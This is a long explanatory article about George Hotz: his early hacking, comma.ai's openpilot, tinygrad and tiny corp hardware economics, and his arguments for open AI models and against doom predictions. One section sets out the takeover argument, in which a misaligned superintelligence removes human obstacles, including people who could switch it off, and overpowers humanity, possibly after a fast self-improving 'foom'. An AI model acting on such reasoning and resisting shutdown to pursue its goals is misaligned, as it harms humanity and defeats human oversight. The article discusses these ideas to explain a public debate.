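# George Hotz on AI: his blog and streams, tinygrad, and his arguments against doom

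## Who George Hotz is and where he publishes

George Hotz (born 1989) is an American programmer and entrepreneur who goes by the name geohot online. He became famous as a teenager for breaking the locks on consumer electronics. In 2015 he founded comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems. In late 2022 he founded the tiny corp, which sells computers for AI work and develops tinygrad, a software framework for writing, training and running neural networks. He argues publicly for AI that runs on cheap hardware many people own, and for open models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run. He rejects predictions of doom, meaning the extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity by AI.

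### From phone locks to cars

In August 2007 the seventeen-year-old Hotz removed the SIM lock that tied his iPhone to a single carrier. He was apparently the first person to do this. Over the next three years he released several jailbreaks, programs that let iPhone owners install software Apple had not approved.

His next target was Sony's PlayStation 3. In January 2010 Hotz announced that he could read and write the console's memory and had reached its hypervisor, the software that controls everything else on the machine. Sony responded with an update that removed OtherOS, the feature that let owners install a different operating system. That December the hacking group fail0verflow showed that Sony had made a mistake in the digital signatures it used to mark software as genuine. On 2 January 2011 Hotz posted the console's private key on his website, which let anyone sign a program so that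 the console would accept it as authorised. Nine days later Sony sued him and members of fail0verflow in a federal court in California on eight claims, including copyright infringement and computer fraud. Hotz and Sony settled in April on the condition that he never hack a Sony product again.

Both episodes were about whether the maker or the owner of a machine decides what runs on it, and much of what Hotz later wrote about AI returns to that question. In July 2014 he joined Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws. He then moved into AI, spending the first half of 2015 at a startup, Vicarious, and founding comma.ai that September.

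The company's early prototype was an Acura ILX that drove itself on a California highway, which led the state's motor vehicle department to send a cease-and-desist letter. The company planned to sell its first product, the comma one, as a $999 device for cars that people already owned. Shortly before it was due to go on sale, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, sent a letter asking about its safety. According to Fortune (2017), the agency threatened daily fines if the startup put untested technology on the road. Hotz cancelled the device in October 2016, tweeting that he preferred "building amazing tech" to "dealing with regulators and lawyers" (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *This Is the Latest Example of Silicon Valley's Disdain for Regulations*).

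A month later comma.ai gave the technology away by posting the code of its driving software, openpilot, on GitHub, along with plans for a device to run it. Fortune (2016) reported that at launch openpilot worked on certain Honda and Acura models and offered lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead. The company said openpilot was as capable as Tesla's Autopilot had been when Autopilot launched.

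openpilot assists a driver and does not replace one. It runs on a small computer that the owner adds to an ordinary car from another manufacturer. By 2020 comma.ai was selling such a computer, the comma two, for $1,000. In the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *George Hotz* episode, Fridman describes a device that keeps the car centred in its lane even where the road has no markings, and that checks that the driver's eyes are on the road. *Consumer Reports*, the American product-testing magazine, ranked openpilot above every other driver-assistance system in November 2020, Tesla's included, with particular credit for keeping drivers engaged. By 2025 the software supported more than 300 car models, and its users had driven over 100 million miles with it.

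The order of events suggests that the regulator was a large part of the reason comma.ai made its code open. A company that publishes code and plans is not selling an untested driving product, and the people who build the device decide whether to use it. Hotz gave Fortune a different reason, saying he wanted to make building one easy "for as many people as possible". There was also a commercial idea, which Fridman summed up as comma.ai seeking to be to Autopilot what Android is to iOS. Apple keeps iOS for its own phones, while Google lets many manufacturers build on Android. Under that plan, comma.ai gives away the software and makes its money from hardware. Hotz applied the same comparison to AI computing in 2023, when he wrote of the tiny corp, "If NVIDIA is the Apple, we are the Android."

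That line comes from *the tiny corp raised 5M*, the funding announcement by geohot (2023). He had started tinygrad in October 2020 as a toy project to teach himself about neural networks, and it was already running the driving model in openpilot when he founded a company around it in November 2022. In the same weeks, he took a twelve-week internship at Twitter to repair its search function, and resigned before the end of the fifth week. The tiny corp's stated goal is "to commoditize the petaflop". A petaflop is a computing speed of a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second. Commoditizing it means making it interchangeable between suppliers, so that competition pushes its price towards cost.

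Hotz stepped down as comma.ai's chief executive in 2018 to set up a research division. In October 2022 he announced that he was taking "some time away", according to TechCrunch's *George Hotz, aka 'geohot,' is leaving Comma.ai for a lofty AI project*. He stayed on as president and sole board member while two colleagues ran the company day to day.

Hotz probably left comma.ai altogether in November 2025, but this is unconfirmed, and neither the company nor the press seems to have announced it. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, one commenter wrote that he had quit the board that month. Another replied that he was still president and owned most of the company. The first then said that Hotz's LinkedIn profile listed November as the end of his presidency, and that there had been no other news of it. He could have kept his shares after giving up his positions.

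### The blog and the livestreams

Hotz publishes his views mainly on a personal blog, *the singularity is nearer*. The title refers to a hypothetical point beyond which technological growth becomes uncontrollable and irreversible. He posts company announcements and short essays on programming, economics and politics, and his tone is blunt and often profane.

*AI coding* (geohot, 2025) is typical of his posts. In it, Hotz argues that an AI that writes programs is best understood as a compiler, the tool that translates a programmer's code into instructions for a machine. On this view, the prompt is the source code, and English is a poor programming language because it is imprecise, it has no specification that the output must obey, and changing one part of a prompt can alter the whole result. Hotz surrounds this fairly technical argument with insults for managers and investors. He later added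 a note saying that he opposes hype, not AI, which he expects to keep improving at a "careful and steady pace", and that a more careful and technical style would get "a lot less traction". The headline claim of a post is therefore likely to be stronger than the position Hotz will defend when pressed, and the qualifications may come at the end or in a reply elsewhere.

The posts keep to no obvious timetable. Two that drew long discussions in 2026 came out three weeks apart, on 21 June and 12 July. These are the main ones on AI:

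- 24 May 2023: *the tiny corp raised 5M*, on the new company and why it exists.
- 12 September 2025: *AI coding*, on the comparison with compilers.
- 17 January 2026: *You have three minutes to escape the perpetual underclass*. The title plays on a fear, common in Silicon Valley, that people who own nothing when AI takes over most work will stay poor for good. It had 162 points, or readers' upvotes, on Hacker News within weeks.
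- By 30 March 2026: *Closed Source AI = Neofeudalism* (2026), on dependence on companies that keep their models to themselves.
- 2026: *The Eternal Sloptember*, on six months of trying out coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with little supervision.
- 21 June 2026: *The Doom Justifies the Valuation*, on what talk of catastrophe does for the market value of AI companies.
- 12 July 2026: a post on whether frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, will keep much of the value they create.

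Hotz often programs live on Twitch, where his channel had more than 83,000 followers in April 2025. He uses his blog to make arguments in writing.

Most of the blog's wider audience seems to come through Hacker News, where readers submit and vote on links. The thread on *AI coding* reached 410 points. *The Doom Justifies the Valuation* had 58 about an hour after a reader submitted it, and the first comments ranged from "I came to the same conclusion" to one from a reader who had stopped taking Hotz seriously because of a proposal to dig canals to carry desalinated water into the American desert. Hotz sometimes replies in these threads, as he did in the one on *AI coding*.

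These threads show how much attention his posts get, but they are a poor guide to what he wrote. Under the June post, one reader complained that another's long reply had little to do with the text. The July discussion on Hacker News began with a line of his about frontier labs and moved on to subscription prices, laptop memory and whether vacuum cleaners have improved. Trade news sites also cover some posts. The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be one of the most costly mistakes* covers *The Eternal Sloptember*, in which Hotz reports that language models produce prototypes quickly but fail on the fine details. He now says he sides with Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two researchers who doubt that such models will ever be truly intelligent.

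### What he believed in 2015

Hotz did not start out as a sceptic of powerful AI. USENIX, a computing research association, published a short biography of him as a speaker at its security conference, Enigma, in January 2016. It describes AI as "the last problem humanity will ever have to solve" and says Hotz "thinks we have about 19 years left on this planet". The biography places his months at Vicarious in "the first half of the year", so it was written in 2015, and the 19 years would end in 2034.

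One line in a speaker's biography is weak evidence of his views. The biography gives no argument for the number, and "left on this planet" could mean that people will be extinct or that they will have moved on to some other form of existence. Still, the line suggests that he expects AI to matter a great deal. The biography also records his belief that "compression is intelligence". The idea is that a program must find regularities in data to store it in less space, and that finding regularities is most of thinking. On this view, intelligence is a kind of computation, and a machine can have as much of it as its hardware and software allow.

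Hotz still reasoned this way in 2023, when he estimated the human brain's computing power at about 20 petaflops and the price of equivalent hardware at roughly $1 million. His later doubts about language models concern one way of building an intelligent machine, so he can hold them and still think that such machines are possible.

### The argument for doom

The case that Hotz now disputes has many versions. Most of them share four steps.

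1. People can build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. The brain is a physical object, and there is no reason to think that evolution stopped at the highest intelligence that physics permits.
2. Its goals need not be ours. This rests on orthogonality, the thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A system could be superb at chemistry and planning and use both to fill the world with something of no value to anyone.
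3. It would gain by removing human obstacles. Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more energy, more materials and no interruptions, and people use energy and materials and can switch machines off. The AI would not have to hate anyone.
4. It would be able to. A system that plans, invents and persuades far better than any human would win a conflict with humanity, or would arrange matters so that no open conflict took place.

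Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend. It tries to make the second step false, and an aligned superintelligence would have no reason to take the third. People who expect doom generally agree that alignment is possible in principle, but they worry that nobody knows how to do it reliably and that a first failure might leave no chance to try again.

That last worry depends a good deal on whether there is a foom, a very fast rise to superintelligence driven by an AI that improves itself. The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in the 1960s. An AI that is good at designing AI builds a better successor, which builds a better one still. Suppose the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The times add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds two years however many rounds there are. If instead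 each improvement is harder to find than the last, by just enough to cancel the designer's greater skill, every round takes a year, and people have time to watch, test and correct. So the dispute over foom is largely about whether the rounds get shorter and what might prevent that, such as a shortage of chips or experiments that cannot be hurried. The four steps do not strictly need foom, since a slow rise could have the same result. But without foom the fourth step is harder to defend, because people would have warning, and perhaps other AIs of similar strength to help them.

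The argument also needs all four steps to be true, so a critic has to refute only one. If someone gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. At 95% a step, it is about 81%. Two people who both find every step plausible can therefore give very different odds that all four are true.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist without a university degree, has argued for this conclusion longer and more insistently than almost anyone. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and was one of the first people to treat alignment as a research problem. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast of long interviews with AI researchers, historians and economists, moderated the debate between Yudkowsky and Hotz in August 2023.

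## tinygrad and the plan to make AI computing cheap

Hotz founded the tiny corp because he feared that a few companies would end up owning most of the world's computing power. He described this fear and his business plan in a May 2023 funding post. He argues that AI chip start-ups fail because of their software and that AMD already sells a good, cheap chip with bad software, so a small team that wrote better software could lower the price of computing for everyone.

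### The argument of the funding post

AI takes enormous amounts of arithmetic, and geohot worries about large organisations controlling most of the machines that can do it. MLPerf, a set of public tests of how fast computers train AI models, partly shows who has the largest machines. What The Chip Happened's *MLPerf Training v6.0*, an analysis for investors, lists only three companies with runs on 2,048 or more chips in the June 2026 round: Nvidia, CoreWeave and Microsoft. Taking part is voluntary, and other companies certainly own machines of that size, but no ordinary buyer does.

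Hotz argued that start-ups had not broken Nvidia's hold on the market because they lacked a decent framework. He counted about ten start-ups that had designed AI chips. Some of the chips worked and offered about as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's, but without a good framework, customers kept buying from Nvidia. In *the tiny corp*, a set of slides about the company, he names Google as the exception, because it wrote its framework TensorFlow before it built its own chips. He still held this view in December 2025, when he wrote that only Google's and Nvidia's chips had ever seen serious use in training. That was too strong, since Anthropic was by then training models on Amazon's chips.

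Hotz planned to start with a chip that anyone could buy and leave chip design until later. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a graphics card for gamers, cost $999, but hardly anyone in machine learning used it. Hotz blamed the software. With two cards in one machine, AMD's driver crashed the whole system about half the time he ran a program. He had tried three times to get PyTorch, the most widely used framework, to run on ROCm, AMD's software for AI work, and each time it crashed or gave a wrong answer. He had built the Nvidia version about ten times without trouble. *Machine Learning Benchmarks on the 7900 XTX*, by the programmer cprimozic, also reports TensorFlow speeds far below what the card should reach, though cprimozic could not rule out a fault in his own set-up.

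The tiny corp planned to write its own framework and driver for AMD's cards and sell computers containing them. If a model runs equally well on any maker's chip, buyers can choose solely on speed per watt and speed per dollar, as cryptocurrency miners do. Hotz wanted 50 companies competing on those terms. He thought even a 3% chance of displacing Nvidia, with its 80% margins, made the attempt worthwhile.

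Cheaper computing would not necessarily address the original fear, which is the weak point in the plan. If the price of a petaflop falls by a factor of ten, a large company can also buy ten times as many for the same money, so its share of the total need not shrink. Low prices do serve Hotz's other stated aim, that everyone should have an AI of their own, because that depends on what one person can afford.

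### What a petaflop costs

Hotz's slides compare AMD's 7900 XTX with Nvidia's A100, a data-centre card that cost at least $10,450. The A100 has a peak speed of 312 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop), and the 7900 XTX has a peak of 123. That works out to about $33 per teraflop for the A100 and $8 for the 7900 XTX.

Hotz estimates that a human brain performs 20 petaflops. Matching that would take 163 of the AMD cards, which would cost about $162,800, or 64 A100s, which would cost about $669,000 at the price in the slides. The podcast Latent Space, which interviewed Hotz, called 20 petaflops "one person of compute" and put the cost of the A100s at $640,000 to $1 million. Hotz's estimate is rough because nobody knows how to convert the activity of neurons into arithmetic, and published figures differ by several orders of magnitude.

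A card is also not a computer. In 2024 the tiny corp began selling the tinybox, a machine with six cards, in a red version with AMD's 7900 XTX and a green one with Nvidia's RTX 4090, also a gaming card. With the peak speeds that TweakTown reported for them, the comparison looks like this:

| Hardware | Price | Peak teraflops | Price per petaflop | Price of 20 petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, card only | $10,450 | 312 | $33,500 | $670,000 |
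| AMD 7900 XTX, card only | $999 | 123 | $8,100 | $162,000 |
| tinybox red (six AMD cards) | $15,000 | 738 | $20,300 | $407,000 |
| tinybox green (six Nvidia cards) | $25,000 | 991 | $25,200 | $505,000 |

Much of the fourfold advantage came from comparing a gaming card with a data-centre card. In complete machines built with each maker's gaming cards, AMD's advantage was about a fifth.

The cost of electricity narrows the gap further. The 163 AMD cards would draw about 58 kilowatts and the 64 A100s about 26. Running continuously for three years at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, the AMD cards would use $228,000 of electricity, more than they cost to buy, and their cost advantage over the A100s would fall from fourfold to twofold. At 3 cents, the advantage would be a little over threefold, which matches the claim in the slides.

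These are all peak speeds. Hotz wrote that AMD's compiler reached only half the peak on a test designed to show it off, and that real programs usually reach about a quarter. A 7900 XTX has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 40 on the A100, so a large model has to be split across more of the AMD cards, which then spend time passing data to one another.

### How tinygrad works

A neural network is mostly arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. A framework offers programmers a list of operations on arrays, and somebody has to write a fast version of each for every kind of chip. According to Hotz's slides, PyTorch had more than 2,000 operations, and its second version brought the minimum set down to 250. tinygrad had 12. AIToolly's *Tiny Corp Unveils Tinybox* (2026) gives the three types they fall into:

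- Elementwise operations work on matching entries, as when two arrays of the same shape are multiplied entry by entry.
- Reduce operations collapse a row or column into one number, such as its sum.
- Movement operations change an array's shape or the order of its entries but not the values.

Matrix multiplication, the main work of most neural networks, is not on the list, because tinygrad builds it from simpler parts. Take a matrix *a* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a matrix *b* with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The method in the funding post first flips *b* so that its columns, (5, 7) and (6, 8), become rows; this is the "permute". It then reshapes both arrays so that every row of *a* lines up with every column of *b*, multiplies the matching entries and adds up each group:

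| Row of *a* | Column of *b* | Products | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (5, 7) | 5, 14 | 19 |
| (1, 2) | (6, 8) | 6, 16 | 22 |
| (3, 4) | (5, 7) | 15, 28 | 43 |
| (3, 4) | (6, 8) | 18, 32 | 50 |

The four sums form the answer, a matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Computing them took eight products, which is 2 × 2 × 2. Multiplying two matrices with N rows and N columns this way takes N³ products. The post uses N = 2,048, which means about 8.6 billion products for an answer with 4.2 million entries.

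At two bytes each, all those products would fill 17 gigabytes. Writing them to the 7900 XTX's memory and reading them back at 960 gigabytes a second would take about 36 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.14 milliseconds at peak speed. tinygrad avoids storing them by using lazy evaluation. It records the operations the programmer writes and runs them only when someone needs the result. By then the record shows that a sum follows the multiplication, so tinygrad fuses the two into one program that adds each product to a running total without storing it. To make the program fast, the compiler must also divide the work into blocks that reuse each number while it is in fast memory near the processor.

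Hotz's case against CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, also rests on this. A CUDA kernel, a program that runs on the graphics chip, can do anything a general-purpose program can, including choosing its next step from data it has just read. No compiler can predict everything such a program will do, so the chip needs extra circuits to guess which data and instructions will come next. Hotz estimated that 95% of AI models do not need this ability, because every calculation and memory address is known before the model runs. In 2023, tinygrad therefore allowed x[3], the entry at a fixed position, but not x[y], where the position depends on another calculation.

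The 95% figure may be out of date, because mixture-of-experts models choose which of their weights to use according to the input, so some of their memory addresses depend on data. Both training tests that Nvidia describes as new in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026) use models of this kind. Years of work have also gone into hand-written kernels. Hotz conceded in his slides that tinygrad would need time to catch up with PyTorch on Nvidia's chips, which he attributed to the far greater effort put into PyTorch.

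### Getting AMD onto the list

Hotz gave the company 6 to 18 months to put AMD on MLPerf, where no AMD chip had ever appeared. The attempt nearly ended in March 2024, when the tiny corp put the AMD tinybox on hold. In a statement reprinted in Phoronix's *Tiny Corp Puts Their AMD-Powered Compute Boxes "On Hold"*, the company blamed the card's firmware, the code that hands out its work. The card crashed, and the company could not find out why, because AMD kept the firmware secret and the card accepted only code that AMD had signed. Hotz had met the same kind of lock on the PlayStation 3. He had been 70% confident that AMD would open parts of the code, according to TechPowerUp's *Tiny Corp. Pauses Development of AMD Radeon GPU-based Tinybox AI Cluster* (2024), but it had not. The company turned to Intel's cards and, "sadly", to Nvidia's.

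Days later the company changed its mind and decided to sell both versions, after finding an obscure code repository, umr, that let it inspect the card when something went wrong. "If you like to tinker and feel pain, buy red," it told customers, in a message TechPowerUp quoted. Late that year, Tom's Hardware's *AI accelerator tinybox pro goes up for preorder for $40,000* noted that the company's own specifications still rated the red box's driver "Mediocre". The tinybox pro contained eight Nvidia cards.

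Even so, Hotz met his goal. In June 2024, thirteen months after the funding post, the tiny corp submitted results for ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, and wrote that it was the first to enter MLPerf's training tests with AMD chips. AMD made its own first submission a year later. The tiny corp's achievement was small, since it entered only one of the nine tests, and AIwire's *MLPerf Training 4.0* (2024) reports that Nvidia came first in all nine.

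AMD then became a partner. In March 2025 it sent the tiny corp two machines with its MI300X data-centre chips, and geohot (2025) announced in *AMD YOLO* that he had bought a quarter of a million dollars of AMD shares. He reasoned that Nvidia could not be worth sixteen times as much as AMD if their hardware was similar and AMD's software was improving. He asked readers to judge the bet after five years.

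By December 2025 AMD was paying the tiny corp to get Llama 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, training on AMD's newer MI350X chips for the MLPerf benchmark. In June 2026 the tiny corp submitted a result for Llama 8B, a model about a fiftieth of that size, on a single machine. Nobody submitted a result for the 405B model on AMD chips in that round. In its statement to MLCommons, the tiny corp said the driver it wrote in Python was faster than the standard one.

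AMD's chips had meanwhile become competitive on small systems. What The Chip Happened calculated that Nvidia's comparable eight-chip machine was only 21% to 26% faster on the two Llama tests that AMD entered. Hotz was right that AMD's hardware was better than its reputation, but much of the evidence came from runs using AMD's own ROCm software. Nvidia chips still produced 197 of the round's 227 results.

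### The machines and the money

After five years of work on tinygrad, the tiny corp had six people and about $2 million a year in revenue from computers, according to *Five years of tinygrad* (geohot, 2025). The profit on those sales is probably modest. TechPowerUp reported that the company expected to spend $1 million on parts for its first 100 boxes, or $10,000 for a machine that sold for $15,000. At the same margin, $2 million in sales would leave about $670,000 a year for six salaries and all other expenses. The AMD contract and the $5 million from investors have presumably covered the remaining costs.

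In October 2026, the company launched its cheapest recent offer, an $11,000 tinybox with four of AMD's Radeon RX 9070 XT cards. The machine has an older processor and an older type of memory, and critics called it expensive. A spokesperson answered, "We strongly encourage others to compete with us" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Tinybox pairs an older 32-core EPYC processor with DDR4 memory*). That reply is consistent with the company's goal of making computing a commodity. tinygrad's current shop page, *the new tinybox*, offers made-to-order machines with up to four cards, shipping in one to eight weeks.

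The exabox, at the other end of the range, is a $10 million computer in a 20-foot shipping container, with AMD or Nvidia chips. daily.dev's *Tiny Corp begins accepting pre-orders for their $10M Exabox* reports a $100,000 deposit and first deliveries planned for mid-2027. The company says the exabox could finish a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations in ten weeks at half its peak speed. That implies a peak of roughly 1,000 petaflops, or about $10,000 per petaflop, half the price per petaflop of the 2024 red tinybox. Twenty petaflops would cost about $200,000 if the exabox arrives as described and its speed is measured at the same numerical precision.

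The most ambitious plan was to sell the output of AI models directly. In March 2026 Hotz was seeking $20 million at a valuation of $200 million, according to TBPN Digest's *Recursive self-improvement is the new AGI* (2026). He planned to buy a building in Oregon for $11.5 million, fill it with 3,000 future AMD cards at $2,500 each, and serve models through OpenRouter, a marketplace where providers compete for users' requests. He expected to earn $600,000 a month from serving models and $100,000 in rent from comma.ai, and to spend about $50,000 a month on electricity. At that rate, the building and cards would pay for themselves in about two and a half years, before wages. To reach his upper figure of $5.4 million a month, tinygrad would have to triple the output of each machine and the company would have to triple the number of machines.

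The plan depended on an AMD card with 96 gigabytes of memory, which did not exist. Zuhair, in *This AI Startup Demands AMD to Build a 96 GB RDNA 5*, dismissed the price as impossible during a memory shortage, noting that Nvidia's 96-gigabyte card sold for $8,000 to $10,000. At $8,000 each, the cards alone would cost $24 million, more than Hotz was raising. The tiny corp said it would build its own board around AMD's chip if AMD did not make such a card. Neither the company nor the press seems to have announced that the tiny corp completed the fundraising or bought the building.

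### Lines of code, and who writes them

Hotz likes to judge tinygrad by how few lines of code it has. In December 2025 it had 18,935, not counting tests, and he expected to finish at about 20,000. He believes 98% of the lines in most software only work around problems in other software. He writes that the programs people normally use to run a language model depend on millions of lines, and that tinygrad is a thousand times smaller.

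Many programmers distrust the measure. In iyaja's Hacker News thread, *Five Years of Tinygrad*, one reader complained that the post hardly mentioned what the project had achieved, and another pointed out that short programs can be very hard to understand. A third commenter on Hacker News had looked at one function in tinygrad and was glad not to have to work on it. Defenders replied that the count is a fair sign of simplicity as long as nobody compresses the code just to lower it. A small codebase makes it easier to support a new chip, which matters to the plan, but it is little indication of speed.

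The company decided that tinygrad would leave alpha, its experimental stage, when it could reproduce a common set of research papers on one Nvidia chip twice as fast as PyTorch. Hotz wrote in December 2025 that it "outperforms PyTorch on many workloads", without naming them or giving figures. That is a weaker claim than the company's test requires, and PyTorch remains the default for most researchers. Hotz's response is partly to let people keep writing ordinary PyTorch code and have tinygrad run it, which has been possible since early 2025.

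Hotz had long expected tinygrad to include a powerful search that would try many ways of writing each kernel and keep the fastest. In November 2026 he wrote in *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (geohot, 2026) that this search "was just an LLM", a large language model, and that Google's Gemini Neon was the first to write kernels better than he could. He had set it to work on tinygrad. Others can do the same for any chip, and in July a start-up called Infinity raised $15 million for an AI agent that gets models running on new chips within days (Dina, 2026, *Infinity raises $15M to make any AI chip inference-ready*). If such agents work well, the software that protects Nvidia from competition will become cheap to copy, as Hotz hoped, but so will the software that was supposed to set the tiny corp apart.

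## Open models, closed labs and who profits from AI

Cheap hardware gives people an AI of their own only if they have a good model to run on it. The owner of a tinybox can download an open model, but can only rent ChatGPT or Claude from the company that trained it. Hotz therefore wants models to be open. He usually also argues that power over AI is safer spread among many owners than held by a few labs and governments, and that AI will create a great deal of value but the frontier labs will keep little of it. He also says that talk of doom, or of a window about to close, mostly serves to support the labs' valuations. Any one of these claims could be true even if the others are false.

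### Who should hold the power

Hotz made the political argument for wide access to AI in a 2023 debate with Connor Leahy. Leahy had co-founded EleutherAI, a grassroots group that builds open models, and by then ran Conjecture, an alignment company. Hotz expected AI to keep getting more capable, and argued that someone who owned far better AI than everyone else would have power that nobody could check. He wanted wide access partly to stop governments from overreaching, and thought no single AI could dominate while many competed.

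Hotz was suspicious of alignment for a related reason. An AI that does exactly what its owner intends is good for the owner, but frightening when that owner is a secret police force. He also argued that pursuing alignment gives people in authority a motive to restrict and control AI.

Leahy replied that giving everyone a powerful AI means giving it to murderers too. An invented example shows why this is hard to dismiss. Suppose a billion people own an AI that can help design a deadly virus, and one in ten million of them, or 100 people, wants to release such a virus. If the authorities have a 99% chance of stopping each attacker, their chance of stopping all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

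Leahy also denied that owning a superintelligence would benefit anyone. He did not expect a time when "anyone has a superintelligence that's helping them out", because researchers were not on track to solve the very hard technical problems this would require. If he is right, handing out copies would spread power among the AIs, not their owners.

The point about control is an argument against closed labs as much as open models, since keeping the weights secret does not help a lab that cannot control its superintelligence. It is a reason to stop building such systems. The point about murderers does favour closed models, even for AI well short of superintelligence. A company can refuse a request or close an account, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

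Hotz developed the political claim in his March 2026 essay *Closed Source AI = Neofeudalism*, which criticises AI that customers can reach only through a company's servers. He compares those customers to serfs because they depend on a company that does not depend on any one of them. He argues that a lab that holds the computers, the researchers and the right to decide who uses the results will centralise power whoever runs it. He does not accuse the people in charge of bad intentions, according to AI Productivity's *George Hotz Argues Closed-Source AI Creates a New Feudal Class System*.

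The essay also answers the common comparison of AI to nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone wants every household to own. According to a summary in a feed of posts from his blog, *the singularity is nearer*, Hotz replies that AI can invent things, so a monopoly on it would grow stronger with time. A company with the best AI can use it to build the next one, whereas a bomb does not help its owner design a better bomb. If that company's technology improves by 30% a year and everyone else's by 10%, it will be about five times ahead after ten years. But the ability to invent also makes AI more dangerous to give away, since a system that can design medicines can probably design poisons.

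Hotz treats the development of AI as inevitable, so he argues that the choice is between access for everyone and control by a few. People who want governments to halt development dispute that it is inevitable. Other positions fall between the two he describes, such as publishing each model after a year's delay, once outsiders have tested it. Hotz's own proposals are less absolute. He wants several competing families of models, affordable hardware, and a right to inspect and modify AI systems, but he would accept closed systems that outsiders can audit where full openness is impractical.

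AI Productivity complained that the essay contains no numbers or concrete examples of harm. Other writers supply some of the missing detail. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, and notes that the universities behind many of the founding discoveries can barely get access to the best systems. The investor David Siegel, writing in Fortune (2026), worries about how the next generation will learn, since "a locked-down system teaches almost no one". Ben Brooks had warned of "digital feudalism" seven months before Hotz complained about feudalism, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025).

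Hotz can take some encouragement from the history of personal computers. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) compares today's AI systems to the large, expensive IBM mainframes of the 1960s and describes how hobbyists who wanted their own computers helped bring about the Apple II. But while computers became useful as they got smaller, AI models have mostly become more capable by getting larger, which favours whoever can afford the biggest machines.

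Publishing a model's weights lets everyone use it, but someone still has to pay to train the next one and then choose to give it away. Most of the companies doing this at the top level are Chinese, and anyone who relies on their models avoids depending on American labs only as long as those companies keep publishing.

### Who gets the money

AI Productivity had another objection to the word "feudalism": a medieval serf could not change lords, while a user can move from ChatGPT to Claude in about thirty seconds. Hotz could answer that a choice of lords is still not freedom, and that a company with its data and daily work tied to one lab will need much longer to switch. But if switching really is easy, no lab can charge much more than its rivals, and the objection becomes the main support for his economic claim.

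Hotz argued in posts on 19 February 2025 and 12 July 2026 that the value AI creates won't go to the labs as profit. In the July post, he wrote that he did not doubt AI would create the value; his argument against the labs' valuations was "that they won't capture it".

Suppose an AI reviews a contract for a law firm. The review is worth $10 to the firm and costs $1 to run, so it creates $9 of value, and the price determines how the firm and the seller split it. A lab with the only capable model can charge $9. If someone then publishes an open model that works equally well, any company with computers can sell the same review, and competition pushes the price down to, say, $1.20.

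The lab can charge more if the open model makes more mistakes. Suppose the open model's review is worth only $8 to the firm and costs $1.20, so the firm would gain $6.80 by using it. The lab could then charge up to $3.20 for its better review before the firm had a reason to switch.

| Situation | Price | Seller keeps | Law firm keeps | Seller's share of the $9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one capable model | $9.00 | $8.00 | $1.00 | 89% |
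| Equally good open model | $1.20 | $0.20 | $8.80 | 2% |
| Slightly worse open model | $3.20 | $2.20 | $6.80 | 24% |

The lab must also pay for training out of what it keeps. With a billion reviews a year and training costs of $2 billion, a monopolist makes $6 billion, a lab with a lead over the open model makes $200 million, and a lab without a lead loses $1.8 billion. So the dispute is mainly about how large a lead the labs can hold and what customers will pay for it.

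Hotz expects the lead to be worth little because he thinks AI is happening "mostly due to Moore's law and general progress in computing" and would happen without the labs. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That doubling alone would cut the cost of computing by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

If the cost of getting the same quality of answer from an AI fell tenfold a year, no lab could charge a high price for the same work for long. That would support Hotz's conclusion but not his explanation, because Moore's law would account for only a small part of the fall. The remaining factor of about seven would have to come from things the labs work on themselves, such as better training methods, smaller models and price cuts. The labs may still fail to profit from this work, because their competitors learn the same methods.

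In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that open models were six to eight months behind closed ones. If costs did fall tenfold a year, a result that cost $1 when a lab first achieved it would cost about 32 cents after six months and 22 cents after eight. The lab therefore has roughly six to eight months to earn back its training costs before it needs something better to sell.

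Prices already differ widely. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash at $0.10 per million input tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at $3.00, which he describes as a 97% discount for comparable performance. The comparison probably favors Qwen too much, because Alibaba ran the evaluations itself, Dubach cites only selected ones, and Flash is the cheap tier of its family. Both models are now out of date.

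A lab's losses alone would not prove Hotz right. The lab could profit from every answer and still lose money overall because it spends more than that profit on training the next model, in the hope of a bigger lead.

A high valuation would not prove Hotz wrong either. It would mean that investors expect a lab to capture a great deal of value, but they could be mistaken. At 25 times annual earnings, a lab valued at $2 trillion would need a profit of $80 billion a year to justify the price.

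AI labs' profits may depend on continued progress. In *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, Thomaaas (2026) thought in July that Anthropic was about to prove a lab could be profitable. The essay adds that labs could end up competing on price if progress slows, because customers can switch easily and rivals can use distillation, which means training a cheap model on the output of a better one. Customers keep paying for the newest model while progress is fast, but open models catch up once it slows.

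A breakthrough would not necessarily bring the labs large profits. Dubach argues in *Is AI Really Eating the World?* that even an AI that could do nearly all human intellectual work would probably arrive at several companies at about the same time. Competition would then push prices towards the cost of running the system, and the gains would go to users, such as drug companies that find better drugs. This assumes that no company gets far ahead, and a lab that went through a foom might have no competitors.

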